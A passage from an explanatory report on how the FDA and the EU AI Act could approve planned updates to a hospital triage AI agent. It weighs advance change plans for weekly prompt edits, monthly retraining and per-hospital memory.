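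The weekly prompt edits are harder to plan because FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. A promise to "improve the prompt as needed" would be too vague. The company could list a few permitted kinds of edit, such as adding a ward's local name or moving a threshold within a fixed range. Any other edit that could significantly affect safety would need a new application. In the EU, a hospital takes on the developer's legal duties if its staff make a substantial modification.

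Memory raises the most doubt because each hospital's agent stores different cases, so after a few months no two agents behave in quite the same way. The FDA allows plans for such local differences but asks manufacturers to justify them, and it suggests setting boundaries for automatic updates. The company could let the agent store local abbreviations but never urgency ratings, limit the number of entries, and test each hospital's agent with its own memory. It would also have to test the model, prompts and memory together, because in an average month the agent might combine a retrained model with four new prompts and thirty days of new memories.

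This agent belongs to both Annex I and Annex III of the EU AI Act. The amended Act requires its assessment to follow the procedure for medical devices, but doesn't expressly settle which of the two starting dates applies, so the company would be safer preparing for the earlier one, December 2027. By August 2027, the Commission must decide where existing product laws give equivalent protection. It could then limit some of the Act's requirements for medical devices, including those in Article 15.

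A change planned under the AI Act may still need separate approval if the system is a medical device. The exemption in Article 43(4) covers only reassessment under the AI Act, and EU medical-device law requires an outside body to approve certain changes that could affect a device's safety or performance.

### Can a regulator approve learning in advance?

The practical case for advance approval is speed. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) explains that change plans are meant to avoid separate approvals for repeated adjustments. The triage company would release 52 prompts and 12 models a year, not counting the memory. FDA aims to decide within 90 days on an ordinary application to clear a device similar to an existing one. If each model needed its own application, the company would have three newer models ready before it received a decision on the first. It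 would probably save its changes for one large annual release, and hospitals would meanwhile keep using a version with known mistakes.

Advance approval can also make the tests more trustworthy, because a company that has to set its pass criteria before it sees the results can't lower them later to pass a model that falls short.

The main objection is that nobody can describe in advance what an agent will learn from patients it has not yet seen. For open-ended learning, the regulator approves a procedure and has to trust the procedure's tests to catch bad results. The experiments described earlier showed that such tests can miss both the combined harm of many small changes and a loss of safety.

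FDA recommends that change plans cover changes that manufacturers can specify and test. It considers most changes to a device's approved uses too difficult to judge in advance. These limits exclude much open-ended learning.

The objection is therefore much stronger against the triage agent's memory than against its monthly retraining, where the task, the type of data and the tests stay fixed. The effects of retraining can still accumulate over many versions. FDA does not intend to re-examine changes made under an approved plan when it reviews a later application, although the manufacturer must summarise them so that FDA understands the device's current performance. But a company that stays within its plan may not need to submit another application for years. A regulator could check for accumulated effects by letting each plan expire after a set number of retrainings, such as twelve, and testing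 the current version before renewing the plan.
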